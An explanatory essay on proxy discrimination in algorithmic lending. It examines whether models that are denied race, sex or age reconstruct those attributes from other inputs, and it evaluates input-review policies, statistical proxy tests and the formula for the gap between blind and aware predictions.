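# Do opaque models end up using protected attributes they were never given?

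## What does it mean to use race or sex when neither is an input?

Many countries forbid lenders, employers and landlords from basing decisions on traits such as race, sex, age or disability, which are called protected attributes. When a computer model makes or helps make the decision, the usual precaution is to leave the attribute out of the model's inputs. Critics in law and computer science have argued for more than a decade that this fails, because the attribute can often be inferred from other facts about a person.

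*Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) audits a US platform where people apply online for unsecured personal loans. Software decides whether to lend and at what interest rate, with no human involvement. The platform's model excludes race and gender to comply with fair-lending law, and instead uses a proprietary list of other facts about the applicant, some traditional in lending and some not. Models of this kind often use thousands of such facts. Income, schooling and neighbourhood all differ on average between racial groups in the United States, and a long list of inputs is likely to include many facts that do. Whether the model still uses race depends on how such models work and on what "use" means.

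### Blind and aware models

A training algorithm builds a predictive model from records of past cases. In lending, each record holds what the lender knew about a borrower at the time of application (the inputs) and what happened later, such as whether the borrower defaulted (the target). The algorithm searches for a formula, the model, that turns the inputs into predictions as close as possible to the recorded targets. The lender then applies the model to new applicants, whose targets are not yet known. Nobody has to specify which inputs matter. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, gives the example of a spam filter. People label a set of e-mails as spam or not spam, and the computer finds the phrases and sender addresses that go with each label.

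Upstart, another US lending platform, makes lending decisions in three stages, according to *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network’s Lending Model* (2021). The report is by Relman Colfax, a law firm that Upstart and civil rights and borrower groups agreed to appoint as independent monitor. First, a model predicts how likely each applicant is to default or to repay early. A pricing program then converts those probabilities into an interest rate. Finally, another program makes an offer if the rate falls within the limits of at least one partner bank, and otherwise declines the applicant. A small shift in predicted risk can therefore change the price of a loan or turn an approval into a refusal.

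Training favours whatever predicts the target. If a protected attribute predicts the target, other facts correlated with it often will too, so training favours those as well. The attribute may be predictive because the groups' circumstances really differ or because the records are skewed. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that in the 1980s a British medical school built an admissions program from its own past decisions, and the program reproduced the earlier selectors' bias against women and people with an immigrant background.

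A model is aware if it receives the protected attribute as an input and blind if it does not. Let X stand for the other inputs, A for the attribute and Y for the target, in this case default. A blind model estimates P(Y | X), the chance of default among people with the same inputs. An aware model estimates P(Y | X, A), the chance of default among people who also belong to the same group. The two estimates differ whenever groups with identical inputs default at different rates.

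Another version of the lending audit, *A Profit-Based Measure of Lending Discrimination* by Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, compares a blind model with an aware one, both built from about 80,000 of the platform's loans. Both models used the lender's own inputs, and the aware one also used estimates of each borrower's race and gender. The blind model underestimated the default risk of Black borrowers and overestimated that of women. The aware model corrected both errors. The researchers estimate that switching to an aware model would lower the approval rate of Black applicants by about 3 percentage points and raise that of women by about 1.5.

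These figures have two limitations. First, the blind model is a reconstruction, because the lender withheld its risk score. Repayment data suggest that the real score has similar errors, since at any given interest rate Black borrowers defaulted more often than White borrowers, and women less often than men. Second, race and gender were estimated from names and addresses, because US lenders are not allowed to collect this information for loans of this type. The estimates are noisy, and they may have given the model information about names and neighbourhoods as well as race. Even so, the comparison counts against a sweeping version of the critics' claim, because adding race and gender would have changed nothing if the blind model had already fully inferred them from its other inputs.

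### Why lenders leave the attribute out

US law recognises two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment, which other countries call direct discrimination, means treating people differently because of a protected attribute, with or without ill will. Disparate impact, elsewhere called indirect discrimination, concerns a practice that is neutral on its face but harms one group more than another. Unequal harm alone does not settle a disparate impact case. Relman Colfax described a three-step test for lending, which considers whether the practice puts a protected group at a material disadvantage, then whether it serves a legitimate business need, and then whether a reasonable alternative would serve that need with less harm. How far either doctrine applies to a model that uses stand-ins for race or sex is legally contested.

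The rule against disparate treatment gives lenders a strong reason to build blind models. With narrow exceptions, a US lender breaks the law if it uses race or sex as a variable in a credit model, whatever the effect on borrowers. The aware model that Coots and colleagues built would be illegal to use, even though it predicted default more accurately for the groups that the blind model misjudged.

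Omission is also easy to verify. An inspector can compare the list of inputs with the list of protected attributes, and a lender can show the result to a regulator. According to Xiang (2022), whether protected attributes are visible in decision-making is a central concern of US anti-discrimination law. The federal housing department once proposed shielding housing algorithms from disparate-impact claims if they used neither protected attributes nor close substitutes for them, but it dropped the language on algorithms from its final rule.

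Many lenders remove the protected attribute, then check the remaining inputs one at a time and remove any that look like proxies, such as postcode. A proxy is an input, or a combination of inputs, that stands in for a protected attribute. This procedure, called input review, assumes that a person can judge whether a variable is acceptable by looking at it.

### Redundant encoding

Computer scientists call leaving the attribute out "fairness through unawareness", and most consider it inadequate. Their main reason is redundant encoding, which means that other data often reveal membership of a protected group, so deleting the "race" or "sex" column does not delete the information. Barocas and Selbst brought this point into legal debate with *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), an essay on employment law that later writers on algorithmic discrimination cite as a starting point.

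*Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) describes a decision-maker who replaces an explicit test for group membership with another test that is practically equivalent. Redlining, the refusal to lend in certain neighbourhoods, is the familiar example. The paper also raises the possibility that a person's group membership could be spread across months or years of online activity, where nobody would recognise it. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) concludes that unawareness, or withholding the protected attribute, is ineffective because the attribute can be predicted from other features.

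Redundant encoding can occur without anyone intending it. *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (Barocas and Selbst, 2015), given to the US employment regulator, describes how the company Evolv built a tool to estimate how soon employees would quit. One of the best predictors was the distance between home and workplace. Because American cities are racially segregated, that distance can also track race. Evolv dropped the variable, while other companies kept it. Barocas and Selbst saw no obvious way to decide how closely an input must track a protected group before it becomes worrying, or how useful it must be to justify keeping it.

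The Evolv example involved a single variable. A combination of inputs that each look innocent is a harder case. Swisher, in *Classifying and Countering AI Proxy Discrimination* (2026), argues that machine-learning models construct their own categories from hundreds or thousands of data points with no obvious link to race or sex, and that these categories can closely match racial or sexual groups without naming them. A hiring tool might score applicants on schooling, commuting distance, word choice and gaps in employment, and a reviewer who checked each input separately might approve them all.

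### Secret rules and rules too complex to follow

People call a model a "black box" for two reasons that need different remedies. Sometimes the owner keeps the model's rule secret. For example, the lender in the audit by Coots and colleagues gave the researchers every input to its model but withheld the risk score. Disclosure solves this problem, whether a court, a regulator or a contract requires it.

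In other cases the rule is too complex for a person to follow even when all of it is available. Upstart took unusual steps to open its model and data to outside scrutiny. By the last of its reports, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor, Relman Colfax, had found no quantitative evidence that individual inputs were close proxies for race, national origin, sex or age. But it would not declare the model free of proxies. Inputs combine into temporary internal variables inside a machine-learning model, and the monitor's tests, which examined inputs one at a time, could not show whether any of those combinations predicted a protected attribute. Other tests might be able to. In its 2021 report, the firm had advised Upstart to keep weighing the risk of hidden proxies, and the feasibility of a more interpretable model, against the benefits of the complex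 one.

Critics of input review hold that opaque models are too complex for a reviewer to sort good inputs from bad, even with full access. "Opaque" in this argument therefore means that people cannot follow a model's workings even after they are published. Redundant encoding does not require such complexity. If a lender turns down everyone in certain postcodes, anyone can understand the rule, yet the postcodes still carry information about race.

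### Three strengths of the claim

"The model uses race anyway" can mean that race can be inferred from the inputs, that the model relies on information about race, or that the model makes the decisions it would make if race were an input. Evidence for one of these claims is often poor evidence for the others.

Recoverability is the weakest claim, and it comes in degrees. To measure it, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, train a separate model to predict the protected attribute from the other inputs. They then compute its AUC, the chance that it scores a randomly chosen member of the group higher than a randomly chosen non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect separation. It describes only the data, because the lending or hiring model isn't used to calculate it.

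Adding more data does not always make a protected attribute easier to recover. In *How Redundant are Redundant Encodings?*, Cheng, Gallegos and colleagues (2023) predicted race for more than five million US patients from their names and addresses. Adding over 1,000 other inputs, including diagnoses, allergies, vital signs and insurance plans, helped little, and race remained hard to predict exactly. But names and addresses already carry a good deal of information about race, so the study shows what medical records add to them, and it remains unclear how much those records would reveal by themselves.

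A model relies on a protected attribute if its decisions depend on information about that attribute. In *What is Proxy Discrimination?*, Tschantz (2022) distinguishes an input's capacity to stand in for an attribute from the model's actual use of that input. Even when a model uses an input that tracks the attribute, it matters why the input improves prediction. Commuting distance might predict resignations because long journeys wear people out, whatever their race. It might also predict them because it identifies a racial group whose members leave because managers treat them badly. Race can be inferred equally well from distance in both cases, but the prediction depends on that information about race only in the second.

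Relman Colfax, the Upstart monitor, found inputs that predicted well whether a borrower was 62 or older, but no evidence that their value to the model came solely or largely from that link with age. *Proxy Discrimination in the Age of Artificial Intelligence and Big Data* (Prince and Schwarcz, 2020) includes a similar condition about where an input's value comes from in its definition of proxy discrimination, which is one of several competing definitions.

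The strongest claim is that the blind model makes the same predictions as a model given the attribute, so that P(Y | X) equals P(Y | X, A) for every applicant. This equality follows when the inputs completely reveal the attribute. But Cheng and colleagues point out that it also holds trivially when men and women with the same inputs default at the same rate, even if the inputs reveal nothing about sex. Agreement between the two models therefore supports the critics' claim only if there is also evidence that the attribute can be recovered from the inputs.

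Unequal outcomes alone do not establish any of the three. Suppose a lender approves everyone who earns above a fixed sum, and 60 of every 100 men but only 50 of every 100 women do. If men and women applied in equal numbers, someone guessing an applicant's sex from the decision would be right only 55 per cent of the time. The rule may use income only to predict ability to repay. And if women default less often than men on the same income, a model given the applicant's sex would decide differently.

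Real disparities are also not conclusive evidence that a model uses proxies for a protected attribute. At Upstart, Relman Colfax found substantial gaps in approval between Black and non-Hispanic white applicants, without adjusting for creditworthiness. A separate proxy analysis suggested that no single input meaningfully predicted race. Equal outcomes are inconclusive too, because a model can contain proxies for a protected attribute without disproportionately disadvantaging any group.

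## Why might judging inputs one at a time stop working as models grow?

Judging inputs one at a time suits a lender that weighs a few facts, because a reviewer can ask what each one has to do with repaying a loan. In *The Input Fallacy*, Gillis (2022) argues that this stops working once a learning algorithm combines many facts. Gillis examines three policies for controlling a model's inputs: excluding the protected attribute, excluding its proxies as well, and allowing only pre-approved inputs. Gillis thinks regulators can no longer learn enough from reviewing inputs and should test the prices the model produces.

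### A simulated mortgage lender

Much of the evidence comes from a simulation that uses a method Gillis first developed with Jann Spiess in *Big Data and Discrimination* (2019). It uses data on about 3,000 mortgage applications from 1990, for which the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston collected unusually detailed information. The roughly 40 variables include debt relative to income, credit history, self-employment and the terms of the loan. The records also give each applicant's race, sex, age and marital status. They show whether the lender approved the application, but not whether the borrower repaid.

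Gillis therefore simulated the defaults. A statistical model estimated how likely each application was to fail, using the recorded characteristics other than race and ethnicity. Gillis rescaled these estimates so that the average for approved loans matched a published default rate, then randomly drew a default or a repayment for each person. Gillis then trained a random forest, an algorithm that averages the predictions of many decision trees, on 2,000 applicants without race as an input. When applied to another 2,000 applicants, the random forest predicted a higher median risk for minority applicants than for white applicants.

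The data are old and include far fewer inputs than the thousands that some lenders now use. The simulated defaults are derived from approvals and rejections, so they partly reflect what loan officers thought of applicants in 1990. Race was not used directly to generate them, which matters for one of the results below.

### Leaving out the attribute

In 2019, a man complained that his Goldman Sachs credit limit was twenty times his wife's. The bank relied on the simplest policy, leaving out the protected attribute, and replied that its algorithms "do not know your gender". Gillis answers that other variables can still give a model that information. Gillis used the other variables in the Boston data to predict age and marital status, which are both protected in US lending. The AUC was 0.84 for whether someone's age was above or below the local median and 0.90 for marital status, where 0.5 is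 guessing.

Gillis regards these figures as a lower bound because the dataset holds mostly traditional lending variables and no purchase histories or online behaviour. That may be too confident, because the article describes each prediction as leaving out only the attribute being predicted. Marital status may therefore have helped to predict age, and vice versa, although a lender that obeyed the rules would use neither.

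Even if a protected attribute can be recovered from a model's inputs, the model may not rely on it, and Gillis's analysis explains why this varies by attribute. Race might predict default only because it correlates with wealth or access to credit, which the lender cannot observe directly. A model that is not given race would then benefit from any sign of wealth, and with good enough data on wealth, knowing race would not improve its predictions. Age is different, because an older borrower is more likely to die before repaying a long loan. Better data will not remove that link and may make age easier to infer. In Gillis's hypothetical example, a lender excludes age but predicts default from customers' Amazon purchases, which reveal their age. The simulation does not measure whether the mortgage model relied on age or marital status.

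### Leaving out the proxies

Removing proxies as well requires defining them. A proxy could be any input that correlates strongly with the protected attribute, or, more narrowly, one that also gives the lender little other information about default. To apply the narrower definition, a reviewer would have to know what causes default, and Gillis doubts that anyone knows this well enough. Even a postcode, the classic stand-in for race, reflects local house prices, which affect default. Many inputs both correlate with the protected attribute and help predict default, and Gillis argues that reviewers usually cannot separate the two roles.

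Gillis tried the correlation definition because it is easier to apply. The lender dropped race and the ten variables most correlated with it, then retrained the model. The gap in median predicted risk between white and minority applicants narrowed but did not close. Some of the narrowing came from having fewer inputs, since a model with less information predicts a risk closer to the average for everyone. Gillis attributes the remaining gap to combinations of inputs, which individual correlations do not capture.

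The gap's persistence is weak evidence that the model used race. Gillis generated the defaults without using race, so any difference in risk between the groups must come from other characteristics, such as debt or credit history. A model that used those characteristics only to predict default would still rate the groups differently.

Gillis also compares how well the loan data and a borrower's postcode area each predict whether the borrower is Black. The article reports that the loan data predicted race more accurately at nearly every cut-off, which would mean that ordinary loan data reveal more about race than postcode, the input usually suspected of revealing it. But the AUC given in the text is higher for postcode areas (0.86) than for the loan data (0.79). The description and the numbers conflict, because a curve that is higher almost everywhere should have the larger area under it.

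The most likely explanation is that the text swaps the two numbers, because the article repeats its conclusion in the introduction and in a summary table. A draft that Gillis dated December 2021 has the same mismatch. If the printed numbers are correct, postcode areas predicted race better, and the example supports the intuition it was meant to refute.

Even if the numbers were swapped, the comparison is between some 40 variables and one, so it does not show that any single loan variable reveals race better than a postcode does. The loan data also include some facts about the neighbourhood, so location may have contributed to both predictions. The comparison would support only the narrower point that a collection of ordinary variables can reveal more than the one variable reviewers know to remove, but that is still a problem for input review.

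### Why intuition weakens as inputs multiply

Two inputs can together reveal a protected attribute even when neither does so alone. Suppose a town's residents are divided equally among northern renters, northern owners, southern renters and southern owners. Members of a minority make up 80 per cent of northern renters and southern owners, but only 20 per cent of northern owners and southern renters. The minority therefore makes up half of all renters, half of all owners and half of each district, so a reviewer who checks housing tenure and district separately will find no correlation with minority status. A decision tree that splits people by district and then by tenure can correctly classify 80 per cent of them.

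Weak signals can also accumulate without any such interaction. For example, 100 yes-or-no facts might each be true of 55 per cent of one group and 45 per cent of another group of the same size. Each fact correlates at only 0.1 with group membership, low enough to pass many reviews, and someone guessing from one fact would be right 55 per cent of the time. If the facts are independent within each group, someone guessing from how many of the 100 are true would be right about 84 per cent of the time. With 400 such facts, they would be right about 98 per cent of the time. Real inputs carry overlapping information, so accuracy rises more slowly and may stall, as it did with the medical records that Cheng and colleagues studied.

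The two examples call for different remedies because the town's pattern matters only to a model flexible enough to combine inputs, whereas the 100 weak signals could enter a simple points-based scorecard that anyone can read. Reviewing a long list of inputs one at a time can therefore fail even if the model is not opaque. Flexible models make review harder still because reviewers must also consider combinations of inputs. Forty inputs form 780 pairs, while 1,000 inputs form 499,500 pairs and about 166 million groups of three. A computer can search many of these for correlations, but nobody can judge whether each one is a fair basis for a loan.

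Judging relevance also becomes harder. A history of repaying loans on time has an obvious connection to repaying the next one. Lenders have found that the type of phone a person owns helps to predict default too, but the reason is less obvious. Gillis points out that buying a new phone is unlikely to change anyone's risk, so the phone must be correlated with something else, perhaps income. The time an applicant takes to fill in an online form is another predictor of default, for reasons that may or may not involve a protected attribute. Learning algorithms find such correlations without explaining them, and a reviewer can invent a plausible reason to keep or remove the input.

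### Approving inputs in advance

Under the third policy, which Prince and Schwarcz proposed for insurance, a lender may use only inputs on an approved list. Gillis objects that nobody has supplied the standard for approval that this policy needs. If an input qualifies by predicting default, the algorithm can identify such inputs better than any committee can, so the list adds no restriction. If only traditional inputs such as income and credit scores qualify, the list shuts out people without a credit history. In 2010 about 11 per cent of US adults had no credit record, and another 8.3 per cent had records that a widely available scoring model could not score.

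Traditional inputs can also measure some people less accurately than others. A credit score that counts mortgage payments but ignores rent will miss evidence of reliability among renters, who disproportionately belong to minority groups. Adding rental records could correct the error, but a list limited to traditional inputs would exclude them. The approved inputs might still reveal protected attributes, as the Boston data suggest.

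Gillis adds that limiting a model to a short list of inputs makes its predictions less accurate. In the simulation, a random forest with a few traditional inputs predicted default worse than one with the full set. This was almost inevitable, because Gillis generated the defaults from the full set. The loss of accuracy in real lending would have to be measured separately.

A more principled standard would allow an input only to the extent that it measures something that determines repayment. Four researchers in law and finance have turned this idea into a statistical test.

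### The input accountability test

*Algorithmic Discrimination and Input Accountability Under the Civil Rights Acts* (Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, 2020) starts from *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, a US Supreme Court case about prison guards. The job required strength, but the prison set a minimum height instead of measuring strength. Women sued and won. Strength was a legitimate requirement and height helped predict it, but the height rule penalised women more than the job's need for strength could justify.

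The test turns that reasoning into two regressions, which are statistical estimates of how one quantity varies with others. The first splits height into a part that strength accounts for and a remainder, ε:

Height = α × Strength + ε

The second checks whether the remainder differs between men and women:

ε = β₀ + β₁ × Female + noise

If β₁ is zero, height differs between the sexes only to the extent that strength does, and the employer may use it. Otherwise, height carries additional information about sex, and the employer must drop it. In lending, the researchers replace strength with what they call the fundamentals, which determine ability to repay and include income, wealth, credit score and living costs. A candidate input fails if the part of it that the fundamentals cannot explain is correlated with race or sex.

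Barocas and Selbst left open how closely an input may track a protected group. This rule lets it do so as closely as the fundamentals do. The rule allows some inequality by design. If women earn less than men, an input that only reflects income will pass, however much it lowers women's scores. Bartlett and colleagues think current law allows that result, so they treat objections to it as arguments for new legislation.

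They tried the test on about 307,000 consumer loans from a lender in Eastern Europe, checking for bias against women. With so many records, even a trivial difference between the sexes is statistically significant, so they instead measured the chance that a randomly chosen woman has a larger remainder than a randomly chosen man. Fifty per cent means no difference, and they tolerated anything within one percentage point of that.

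Three of 37 inputs failed. One was a category of marital status labelled "non-civil marriage". Borrowers in this category defaulted less, so the model gave them better scores, but women were less likely to belong to it than their fundamentals would predict. The other two were the loan-to-value ratio on earlier purchases of goods and whether the applicant gave an employer's phone number. Removing all three reduced the AUC for predicting default from 0.7434 to 0.7409. Fundamentals alone achieved 0.7217, so the remaining inputs kept almost nine-tenths of the gain in AUC.

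Gillis expects the test to be far more restrictive. Even traditional inputs might fail it, and lenders might have to stop tailoring prices to borrowers altogether. The trial counts against that prediction for non-traditional inputs, since 34 of the 37 candidates passed. The researchers didn't test the prediction for traditional inputs, because they used credit scores, income and past borrowing to define the fundamentals.

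The low failure rate also depends on how the researchers set up the trial. Living in a large city raised a borrower's predicted risk, and women were slightly more likely to live in one than their fundamentals suggested. This difference was more than four times its standard error, so an ordinary significance test would have rejected the input. It passed because the trial used an alternative measure, which was 50.3 per cent and within the tolerance. Being widowed had a much stronger link with sex, at 53.6 per cent, but passed because it lowered predicted risk and so favoured women. Marital status is protected in US lending, so an American lender could not have used that input anyway.

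Gillis also objects that nobody has a complete list of fundamentals or can observe all of them. Lenders rarely know an applicant's wealth, for example, and have to infer it from other facts. Bartlett and colleagues acknowledge that the test has difficulty with unobserved and badly measured targets. Suppose height were related to sex only through strength, but the employer measured strength with random error. The first regression would explain too little of height, some true strength would remain in ε, and height would fail the test despite being a legitimate input. Systematic error can have the opposite effect. If credit scores understate the reliability of minority borrowers, an input that reproduces that error will look fully explained and pass.

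The test's most serious weakness, which less formal reviews share, is that it judges each input separately. The trial used a model without interactions between inputs, and Bartlett and colleagues listed interactions and more machine learning as future work. Two inputs that pass individually could combine as district and tenure do in the imaginary town. Many small remainders, each within the tolerance, could also add up. Gillis's reply is therefore a sound objection to relying on the test as a safeguard for large, flexible models, but not a sound prediction that lenders would have almost no inputs left. The test does improve on intuition for simple models with few inputs and well-measured fundamentals.

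### What lenders do in practice

For *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, vendors and regulators about how US financial institutions check their models for discrimination. Everyone they interviewed at an institution covered by fair-lending law described a team dedicated to these checks. Many said their institution first rates each model by risk, then does the most thorough testing on the models that affect consumers most directly.

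These teams review the inputs to guard against disparate treatment. One interviewee said most firms begin with a qualitative review, in which staff look for protected attributes and ask whether each remaining input is "intuitively related to credit worthiness". The firms then use a quantitative review to find inputs that are "highly correlated with a prohibited basis", meaning a protected attribute. In Gillis's terms, lenders combine the first two policies and add a judgement of relevance like the one behind the third.

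The results often go into what one interviewee called "green and yellow and red lists for variables", a phrase quoted in Sharma's *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (2026). Sharma works for the lender Upstart but writes in a personal capacity. According to Sharma, lenders typically remove an input once they identify it as a proxy, but regulators have given them no concrete measure for deciding which inputs are proxies. The lists therefore depend on convention. The industry accepts credit scores, for example, even though average scores clearly differ between racial groups. Reviewers also treat a score as one input, although it combines many facts about a person, and Black and colleagues note that fair-lending law does not cover the companies that sell scores.

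After the interviews, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator of lenders, removed liability for disparate impact from its main regulation on credit discrimination. Black and colleagues say this leaves open whether the underlying statute still prohibits disparate impact. Because lenders review inputs mainly to avoid disparate treatment, the change gives them no obvious reason to stop those reviews. The lists may become a larger part of the checks for discrimination that lenders still do.

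Sharma proposes a more exact way to draw up such lists. An ordinary correlation averages over everyone, so it can miss an input that reveals the group membership of only a few people. Sharma's test instead divides an input's values into ranges and finds the range in which the protected group is most concentrated. It flags the input if the group's share there reaches a threshold T:

T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)

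Here π is the group's share of all applicants, and B is the strength of evidence that the lender requires before calling an input a proxy. The threshold rises with the group's share. With B set at 19, it is 95 per cent for a group that makes up half of applicants and about 37 per cent for a group that makes up 3 per cent. A fixed threshold of 95 per cent would require evidence about 32 times as strong for the smaller group, so it would tend to miss proxies for small minorities. The lender still has to choose B, and Sharma suggests using inputs that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores, as reference points.

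Sharma also proposes correcting the inputs that fail instead of removing them. A second model uses each applicant's other inputs to calculate a correction and adds it to the failed input, so that the adjusted values no longer single out the group. In experiments on artificial and public data, the adjusted inputs revealed less about group membership, and using them gave better predictions than removing the inputs.

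But the main model also receives the inputs that the second model used to calculate the correction. In principle, a flexible enough model could work out the correction and subtract it to recover the original value. The adjusted input would then pass a review by itself, even though the full set of inputs would reveal as much about the protected attribute as before.

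## When does a blind model predict as if it had the attribute?

Recoverability affects a blind model's predictions only if the attribute also helps predict the outcome among people who are otherwise alike. A short derivation combines these two conditions in one formula, which applies to both simple and opaque models because it compares the best possible predictions with and without the attribute.

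### The gap between blind and aware predictions

As before, X stands for the inputs other than the protected attribute, and Y for the outcome, which is 1 if a borrower defaults and 0 otherwise. The attribute A is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else. The derivation needs two more quantities:

- p(X) is the chance that a person with inputs X belongs to the group.
- D(X) is the difference that membership makes once X is known. In lending, it is the default rate of members with inputs X minus the default rate of non-members with the same inputs.

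Suppose that among borrowers with identical financial records, 20 per cent of group members default and 10 per cent of other borrowers do. D is then 10 percentage points. The best aware model predicts 20 per cent for members and 10 per cent for the others. A blind model has to make the same prediction for everyone with the same inputs, and its best choice is the average of the two rates, weighted by the chance of membership:

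P(Y | X) = P(Y | X, A = 0) + p(X) D(X)

If the inputs imply a 60 per cent chance of membership, the blind model predicts a default rate of 16 per cent. *A Discussion of Discrimination and Fairness in Insurance Pricing* (Lindholm, Richman and colleagues, 2022) gives the general form of this rule, in which the blind price is the average of the aware prices for the attribute's possible values, weighted by their probability given the inputs. An algorithm that fits past defaults closely enough will arrive at this average without a separate step that guesses the attribute.

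The prediction of 16 per cent is 4 points too low for members and 6 points too high for the others. In symbols, the two errors are (1 − p)D and pD. Squaring each error and weighting it by the share of people who experience it gives:

p × [(1 − p)D]² + (1 − p) × [pD]² = p(1 − p)D²

In the example, this is 0.6 × 4² + 0.4 × 6², or 24 squared points. Averaging over all applicants gives the overall distance between the best blind and the best aware predictions:

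average squared gap = E[ p(X) (1 − p(X)) D(X)² ]

The same quantity measures how much accuracy a model loses without the attribute. *Decorrelated Variable Importance* (Verdinelli and Wasserman, 2021) shows this for input variables in general. If that quantity is zero, a lender that wants only accurate predictions gains nothing by learning the attribute.

The gap is zero for an applicant in two situations. In reconstruction, the inputs reveal the attribute, so p is 0 or 1. In redundancy, the attribute adds nothing to the other inputs, so D is 0. Both can occur in the same model for different applicants.

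Lindholm and colleagues construct a case of pure redundancy in insurance. Their hypothetical insurer uses two inputs, which have correlations of 0.1 and 0.9 with a continuous protected attribute, such as age. Together the inputs account for 82 per cent of the attribute's variance, so the attribute is highly recoverable. But expected claims depend only on the first input, and the second affects only how much claims vary around that expectation. The best blind and aware prices are therefore identical, and would remain so if the correlations changed. Gillis's simulated mortgage defaults have a similar structure, because the simulation did not use race directly to generate them.

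### Adding up weak clues

Many weak signals can together identify a group, as in the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no facts. They can also bring a blind model's predictions closer to those of an aware one. For example, two groups of equal size might have default rates of 10 and 20 per cent among people with identical financial records. The blind model is also given some yes-or-no clues, each true of 60 per cent of the higher-risk group and 40 per cent of the lower-risk group. Within each group, the clues are independent of one another and unrelated to default.

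Each clue has a correlation of only 0.2 with membership of the higher-risk group. A true clue multiplies the odds that a borrower belongs to that group by 60/40, or 1.5, and a false clue divides them by 1.5. A borrower with 15 true clues out of 25 has five more true clues than false ones, so the odds of membership are 1.5 to the fifth power, or about 7.6 to 1. That is an 88 per cent chance, so the blind model predicts a default rate of 18.8 per cent.

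The table shows how the blind model changes as clues accumulate. The third column gives the difference between its average predictions for the two groups, which would be 10 points in an aware model. The last column measures how far a typical blind prediction is from the aware one, calculated as the square root of the average squared gap.

| Clues | Group guessed correctly | Part of the 10-point difference restored | Typical distance from the aware prediction |
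|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0 points | 5.0 points |
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 points | 4.9 points |
| 25 | 85% | 5.6 points | 3.3 points |
| 100 | 98% | 9.3 points | 1.3 points |

With one clue, the model predicts 16 per cent for borrowers who have it and 14 per cent for those who don't. Since many borrowers in both groups have the clue, the average predictions for the groups differ by only 0.4 percentage points. With 100 clues, the blind model reproduces most of the difference between the groups that the lender tried to exclude.

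The second column rises faster than the third. With 25 clues, someone can guess the group correctly 85 per cent of the time, but the model restores only 56 per cent of the difference. A guess can count as correct even when the clues only slightly favour it, whereas the model's prediction stays near the middle when the clues are mixed. A high rate of correct guesses can therefore exaggerate how closely a blind model's predictions match those of an aware one.

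Partial reconstruction also shifts some of the higher price onto members of the lower-risk group who resemble the higher-risk group. Some of them will have 15 true clues out of 25. The blind model gives them a predicted default rate of 18.8 per cent. An aware model would predict 10 per cent, the actual rate for people in their group with the same financial records.

This happens only if the attribute helps predict the outcome. If both groups defaulted at 15 per cent, the same 100 clues would still identify the group 98 per cent of the time, but they would not help the blind model predict default. The last two columns would then contain only zeros.

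### Why matching predictions do not reveal the cause

An auditor who trains one model with the attribute and one without it cannot conclude from nearly matching predictions that the blind model has reconstructed the attribute. Under the formula, a typical distance of 1.3 points could come from a blind model that relies heavily on 100 clues about the group, when the real difference between the groups is 10 points. The same distance could come from a model with no clues about the group, when the real difference is about 2.6 points.

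A small group can produce the same result. Suppose the group makes up 3 per cent of borrowers, the difference in default rates is again 10 points, and the inputs reveal nothing about membership. The blind model predicts 10.3 per cent for everyone. That is nearly right for 97 per cent of borrowers, so the typical distance is only 1.7 points, but the model understates every group member's risk by 9.7 points. An auditor who averages over all borrowers could mistake this for reconstruction.

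*A survey of bias in Machine Learning* (2020) reports an experiment on Adult, a standard collection of US census records for predicting income. The researchers trained several algorithms with and without gender, and found that removing it barely changed the models' accuracy or the disparity between men and women. They thought the algorithms had very probably reconstructed gender from correlated variables. They may be right, but the result would be the same if gender added little predictive information beyond the other variables. To tell these explanations apart, they would need to know how well the other variables predict gender, and whether men and women who match on those variables have different incomes.

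Accuracy is a particularly poor guide when a model only sorts people into two categories. In the clue example, every predicted default rate lies between 10 and 20 per cent, so a program that labels someone a defaulter only when the predicted rate exceeds 50 per cent would label nobody a defaulter. Its accuracy would be the same with or without the attribute, but a lender that used the underlying predictions to set interest rates would charge different rates in the two cases.

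Measuring D(X) directly would settle the matter, but this gets harder as reconstruction becomes more complete. A typical member of the higher-risk group has 60 true clues out of 100. Among borrowers with that many, members of the group outnumber non-members by about 3,300 to 1, so there is almost nobody to compare them with. More generally, Verdinelli and Wasserman explain that when a variable is strongly correlated with the others, some combinations of values hardly occur in the data, and any estimate for those combinations is an extrapolation.

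Verdinelli and Wasserman instead propose measuring a variable's importance by how far predictions would change without it if it were independent of the other inputs. This measure would equal 25 squared points in every row of the table for the clue example and zero under redundancy, so in principle it separates the two explanations. But they found it hard to estimate without assuming a particular form for the variable's effect. So when the inputs almost completely reveal the attribute, a claim about whether the attribute itself matters depends partly on assumptions that cannot be checked against the data.

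### Omitted-variable bias

Economists met the same problem in simpler models before machine learning became common. Pope and Sydnor (2011), in *Implementing Anti-discrimination Policies in Statistical Profiling Models*, treat it as omitted-variable bias, which arises when a regression leaves out something that affects the outcome and the remaining variables absorb part of its effect. They also propose a way to remove the absorbed part while keeping the contentious variables. Suppose that the outcome follows a linear rule with one input:

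Y = b₀ + b₁X + βA + noise

If a lender leaves out A and fits the regression to X alone, the coefficient on X becomes:

b₁ + β × Cov(X, A) / Var(X)

The second term is the attribute's effect, β, multiplied by the slope of a line that predicts the attribute from the input. It is zero if β is zero, which is redundancy, or if the input and the attribute are uncorrelated. In the second case, the input does not stand in for the attribute, but the blind and aware predictions still differ because the blind model omits the attribute's effect.

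An invented society in Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, shows the formula at work. Everyone earns 1,000 a month plus 100 for each year of education, and immigrants then lose 500 because of prejudice. A data scientist has records for ten people. The immigrants average 4 years of education and the natives 6.6. A regression on education alone produces this rule:

salary = 602 + 128 × years of education

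The extra 28 per year is omitted-variable bias, and Žliobaitė points out that collecting more records would not remove it. Over the 2.6-year difference in average education, it reproduces about 73 of the 500 that immigrants lost to prejudice, or roughly 15 per cent. That percentage is the square of the correlation between education and immigrant status, just as a clue with a correlation of 0.2 reproduced 4 per cent of the difference in default rates.

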